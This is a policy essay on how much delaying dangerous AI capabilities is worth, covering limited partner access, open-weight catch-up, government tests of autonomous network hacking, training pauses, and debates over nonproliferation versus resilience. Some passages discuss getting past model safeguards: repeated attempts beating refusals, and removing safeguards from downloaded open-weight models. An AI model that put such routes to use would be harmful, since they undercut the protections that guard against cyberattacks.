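Safeguards slow attackers but do not stop all of them. OpenAI tested its later models on requests designed to get forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of these requests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That figure is probably too high for one user, because attempts are not independent and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely.

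The more serious threshold is an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model tested, had not reached Mythos Preview's level. It roughly matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. By October, GLM-5.3 was only slightly behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

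The first partners therefore had a head start of about six months over an attacker who needs a model without safeguards. Many of them had a few more weeks because they were already using Mythos Preview before the launch. The organisations that joined on 2 June had a head start of about four months. Everyone else had a public warning in April and weaker models to search for vulnerabilities.

The most capable models are now much stronger than Mythos Preview. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed and that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched the safeguards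 off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error made the start easier. Even so, a partner that had fixed every flaw Mythos Preview could find might still be vulnerable to a model this much stronger. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

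### The dispute over who received access

Glasswing left out firms in China and Russia, whose products people in other countries also use. Attackers already exploit flaws in Chinese routers and cameras on a large scale to build networks of infected devices, which they can then use to attack anyone. Helping the makers fix those flaws would also have protected users outside China. Anthropic's ban is older than Mythos Preview, and the company argues that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Another, more practical argument for the ban is that Chinese rules require firms to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, so the ministry would have learned of whatever the model found before most users had a patch. Because the model finds so many flaws, that seems a good reason to exclude the firms, though it leaves their customers exposed.

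Anthropic scanned many small software projects itself, gave money to organisations that support them and let maintainers apply for access, but the volunteers who run these projects lacked time to deal with the reports. By late May, companies had used a public Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were this fast mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

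Other projects got some help indirectly, as independent researchers moved to software that the partners' teams weren't searching. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in other non-Chinese code. Part of the decline may have started before the launch.

A more basic objection is that one company decided whose software to protect first. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the programme a departure from how companies had released such models before. Anthropic's rule of choosing partners whose failure would harm the most people is defensible, but nobody outside the company could appeal against its choices. In April, Anthropic conceded that an independent body might be a better home for the work in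 the medium term. In June, when about 200 organisations had the best tools available, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

Bruce Schneier doubted Anthropic's evidence as well. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic replied that most were still within the usual 90 days allowed for a fix, and that it could not publish details without endangering users. It also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Schneier was right that outsiders had to take the totals on trust in June. The tests mostly support Anthropic's view of the model's ability, although GPT-5.5 was close. Mosk's figures, drawn from public records,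 have since confirmed a large increase in disclosures, but not the total of 10,000.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department also restricted access, using export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including defenders. The company said the order might be a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable 5. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

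The department lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

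## What a delay is worth to those who must respond

A delay prevents harm only if somebody uses it. Two extra weeks may save the banks in the card-cloning example millions of dollars or nothing, depending on how far along their repairs are when the method becomes widely available. The same is true for hospitals that need to install a patch and governments that need to pass a law.

### Responses that work only when complete

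Some responses do nothing until they are finished. Suppose the banks decide to make every payment terminal reject the old cards, and a gang that finds even one unconverted terminal can use it to steal everything it wants. Let W be the number of days until the method would become widely available, D the length of the delay, and T the day on which the banks finish. The delay changes the outcome only if the banks finish after day W but no later than day W + D. If L is the loss they would then avoid, the delay is worth

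L × P(W < T ≤ W + D),

where P stands for probability. As an illustration with invented numbers, let L be $100 million and D 14 days, and suppose the banks are equally likely to finish at any time between day 60 and day 120.

| Wide availability without the delay | Chance that the delay decides the outcome | Value of the 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 40 | 0% | $0 |
| Day 50 | 7% | $7 million |
| Day 80 | 23% | $23 million |
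| Day 130 | 0% | $0 |

Two extra weeks don't help the banks in the first row, because they are too far from finishing, or in the last row, because they have already finished. Delay also has costs. If secrecy cost $1 million a day, perhaps because honest engineers couldn't study the method, a 14-day delay would be worth its $14 million cost only in the third row.

The formula assumes that the whole loss comes at once. If thieves instead steal $1 million each day until the banks finish their work, the delay saves $1 million times the expected number of days between W and W + D on which the work is still unfinished. In the first row, that is the full $14 million, because the banks would certainly still be working. In the third row, it is $7.7 million. A short delay can therefore reduce losses from steady fraud even when the response is far from complete, although the same delay can be worthless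 against a single catastrophic theft.

### Responses that work by degrees

Patching protects one machine at a time. Suppose the protected share after t days is 1 − e^(−t/30), which means that about 3 per cent of the remaining machines get the patch each day. This is also an illustration, not a measurement. Two extra weeks raise the protected share from 37 to 61 per cent if they come at day 14, but only from 95.0 to 96.9 per cent if they come at day 90. In general, the gain is

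e^(−W/30) × (1 − e^(−D/30)).

The first factor is the share of machines still exposed at day W. For a 14-day delay, the second factor is 0.37, so the delay always protects 37 per cent of the machines still exposed. Few machines are still exposed by day 90, so a delay then protects few.

Real patching is usually slower. At the typical pace before WannaCry, half the patches were installed after about 100 days. At that pace, two extra weeks starting at day 14 would raise the share installed by 8 percentage points, and two starting at day 90 would raise it by 5. Each extra week adds less than it would with faster patching, but its timing matters less.

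The last few machines to be updated may also be the most important, such as hospital scanners that the staff can't update themselves. The time t is measured from the day people start work, not from the day of the leak, so if nobody has told them about the danger, t stays at zero during the delay.

The curve assumes that people work at the same pace throughout, which may not be true in AI safety research. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that time gained late in the development of advanced AI is worth more than time gained early, which is the reverse of the pattern for patching. Late in development, the risk from rushing is higher, and researchers have more capable AI systems to help with safety work.

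### What fits in days, weeks, months and years

Public authorities can do some things within days of a leak, but others take longer than most head starts last.

| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| Incident report under New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| US order restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days after their release |
| US emergency directive on the Log4j flaw, 2021 | 6 days for federal agencies to act |
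| Incident report under California's SB 53 | 15 days |
| International convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | 6 months from the Chernobyl accident to force |
| SB 53 itself | 12 months from bill to force |
| The RAISE Act itself | 22 months from bill to force |
| The EU's AI Act | 39 months from proposal to force |

Within a few days, an authority that already has the legal power can order a company to withdraw a product or an agency to patch its systems. Weeks are enough for a formal report and an urgent round of repairs. A large repair campaign such as Project Glasswing takes months, and so does a law passed unusually fast. Broader laws take years, as do most treaties that need inspections. The nuclear convention took only six months because it followed a disaster and mainly required governments to tell one another about accidents. The Baruch Plan, which would have required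 far more of them, never came into force.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that an enforceable US federal rule takes four to six years from the start of the process, including 12 to 24 months for an agency to publish a draft and consider public objections. The estimate is unofficial, and California was much faster, partly because the main duties are in SB 53 itself. But even 12 months for that one stage is longer than the six or so that Glasswing's first partners had before an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview. A legislature that starts work after a leak will usually be too late to help with that leak, but its law can give officials powers they can use on the first day of the next one.

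Faster reporting has the same effect as a longer delay. Suppose defenders would have a 30-day head start if they all heard of the leak at once, and protection follows the 30-day curve. They can protect 59 per cent of machines in the time left if they hear on day 3, but only 39 per cent if they hear on day 15. The legal deadlines don't guarantee that they will hear even by day 15. The deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, and the report goes to a state office, which would still have to warn the people at risk. SB 53 requires a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it counts the theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result, so the law might not require a report until the head start is over.

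### How six weeks can become three days

Pausing one step of a project may delay the result by much less than the length of the pause. If a thief needs both the cloning method, expected on day 50, and a machine, expected on day 60, holding back the method for 14 days delays the first theft by only four days, from day 60 to day 64. If the thief needs only one of two methods, expected on those same days, holding back the first for 14 days delays the theft by ten days, because the thief will use the second method on day 60.

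On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably its behaviour matches what its developers intend). No security incident had prompted the decision.

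The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the pause would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic stopped one training run but continued its research and development.

A companion piece, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), discusses a plan by OpenAI's chief scientist to cap how good pretrained models may become. Under the cap, researchers would keep finding better algorithms without using them in a new model. Once the cap ended, a company could apply all of them at once and return to something near its earlier course. Someone could also leak or steal the unused algorithms in the meantime. Existing pretrained models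 may already be good enough for later stages of training to turn them into AI that can automate AI research, in which case a pause in pretraining would hardly matter.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop its successors. Amodei proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Based on the models, these waits would probably achieve far more than the pause, even though they look shorter or not much longer.

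| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week pause in pretraining | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to the full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to the full automation of AI research |

The figures for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the others come from Lifland. A repeated wait adds up because each model helps to build the next, but it gains only months because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms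 the other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty around the medians is wide. The contrast between a single pause and a repeated wait is probably more reliable than any of the numbers.

The two or three days also measure only one benefit of the pause. Anthropic's security staff had the full six weeks to prepare before the company began training the model whose weights they would have to guard, while a hospital preparing for attacks by more capable AI gained only two or three days. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair measure of what Anthropic gave up, but it shows little about how much time everyone else gained.

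It is hard to verify even how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Others replied that lying about the pause would be a foolish way to lose trust, and that somebody inside the company would expose it. Neither reply settles how much Anthropic gave up, because it could have paused as announced and still given up little.

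### Adaptation or lasting nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping AI that could cause mass harm away from terrorists and other malicious groups indefinitely. Under their plan, governments would track advanced computer chips, developers would guard model weights, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks. The case for lasting control is strongest where no defence is in sight, because in the formula for a response that works only when complete, a delay of any length is worth nothing if the response never arrives.

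Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that such attacks are a serious danger but rejects the plan. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed capability. A government can monitor the few companies able to train the best current model. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid stays equally dangerous while the cost of reproducing it falls, so the number of people to monitor keeps growing. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

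Toner proposes instead using the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In that time, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, get new defensive tools into common software, and plan for recovery after a major attack. Against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as a sketch, not as expert recommendations.

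Restricting access lengthens the buffer by moving its end later, and better forecasting lengthens it by letting people start work sooner. A forecast that comes two weeks earlier gives defenders as much extra time as two more weeks of restriction, without keeping the technology from anyone. Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, because company tests showed that the ability was coming. On that view, defenders have now had more than a year to prepare.

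Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for describing AI as a "normal technology", are more sceptical of restrictions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it and leave a society that had relied on it with few other defences. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is computer security, where free tools have for years found flaws far faster than people can. Defenders used these tools too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites.

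Governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while the executive can act alone to restrict a company. The order against Anthropic took three days, but hospitals and schools would need years of funding to become harder to attack.

All sides accept that a short delay can help. Kapoor and Narayanan write that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent, and has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want lasting control, but their measures would produce a delay even if they eventually failed.

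The dispute is therefore mostly about what should happen after the first months. The evidence from 2026 seems to fit Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that restrictions gain a few months at most better than an estimate of a year or two, at least for hacking by well-equipped groups. Permanent control of a software capability seems unrealistic when its price falls so quickly. Biology is less clear, because an attacker still needs materials and equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want to track access to dangerous materials, which is also a lasting restriction, though not on AI.

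Adaptation may also fail. Toner warns that someone could find a technique that makes models already released to the public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Several threats might also arrive too close together for anyone to deal with them all.

### Who gains from a secret

A more radical criticism comes from *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a LessWrong post. Its author argues that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person, or everyone knows it. A secret shared by a few people will get out eventually, so guarding it is "basically just a power play" that lets them benefit first. The author also doubts that anything can be very dangerous once everybody knows how it works, and concludes that whoever knows such a secret should broadcast it, after some form of responsible disclosure to the government.

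WannaCry is a strong counterexample to the claim about danger, because the flaw, the tool and the patch were all public by then. The author also concedes that a secret may be stable for a long time, even if not forever, which is enough for a delay to be useful. One commenter distinguishes information that would cause catastrophe whatever anyone did from information whose harm people can reduce, and favours responsible disclosure overall. During the delay, people can also work on the general problem behind a particular secret. For example, while one card-cloning method stays private, banks might replace the whole card design, which would also defeat methods that nobody has found yet.

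The complaint about power is harder to answer, because the holders of a dangerous secret do gain an advantage over everyone else and have a reason to call it dangerous for longer than it is. For example, Glasswing's partners could repair their products before smaller competitors could. A fixed end date, like the 90-day deadlines for software flaws, limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. The same would be true of an independent body that chose who had early access.

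### Keeping defenders and voters uninformed

Secrecy can also hide a danger from the people who need to prepare for it. On the same illustrative curve, a 30-day head start protects 63 per cent of machines if every defender knows of the danger. Suppose stricter secrecy doubles the head start to 60 days, but only half the defenders hear of the danger. Those who know protect 86 per cent of their machines and the rest protect none, so the overall share falls to 43 per cent. The longer delay protects more machines only if more than 73 per cent of defenders know.

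Someone guarding a secret can often avoid this trade-off by announcing the danger and what to do about it, while keeping the method private. Anthropic did this when it announced Mythos Preview. The approach doesn't work when the secret is mainly that something is possible, which was partly true of the atomic bomb.

Voters also need information to judge whether officials are using their powers well. Kapoor and Narayanan object to emergency measures that bypass the ordinary process of government, because that process exists to hold officials to account. A government could publish its reasons and accept a time limit while keeping technical details secret. Voters would find it harder to tell whether the danger had been real, because a successful response leaves little evidence of it.

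### Drawing attention to the secret

Suppression can backfire, as it did with *Spycatcher*, and online this can happen within hours. In 2007 the organisation behind the copy protection on HD DVDs demanded that websites remove a 32-digit key that unlocked the discs. Users of Digg, a news site, reposted the key faster than staff could delete it, and Digg stopped trying to remove it the same day. The key soon appeared on hundreds of thousands of web pages.

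As a rough illustration, suppose a secret is spreading at R = 1.2 with a generation time of one week, and lawyers permanently silence nine in ten of its current holders. If the publicity raises R to 1.5, fewer people will learn the secret each week for about ten weeks, but after that more will learn it each week than if the lawyers had done nothing. An intervention that attracts publicity may therefore make sense when defenders need only a month to respond, but be a mistake when they need a year. Quiet requests to a few holders are less likely to raise R than public threats, and preventing the leak in the first place is safer still.

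### When nobody uses the time

The NHS had enough time to install the patch before WannaCry, but nobody made sure that every trust did so. It might have helped to give a named person in each trust a deadline and the duty to report whether the work was finished.

Governments can decide in advance how to use a delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that AI companies spend on making models more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid, AI-driven phase of progress by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime. Without such a regime, the companies could move the computing power back and progress would speed up again. Larsen and Dean argue that even a temporary slowdown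 is worth having unless the later speed-up does more harm than the extra time did good.

A developer may also be able to get much of the benefit of a delay without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, if full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51 per cent without changing when new capabilities arrive. Of the rules tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

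The 75 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends on how much service the regulator lets customers lose and how quickly safety research pays off. Still, the result suggests that, for work the company can do itself, the amount of useful work may matter more than the length of the delay. A hospital or a water utility that needs time to replace old equipment gains nothing from the company's extra safety research unless it makes an attack less likely.
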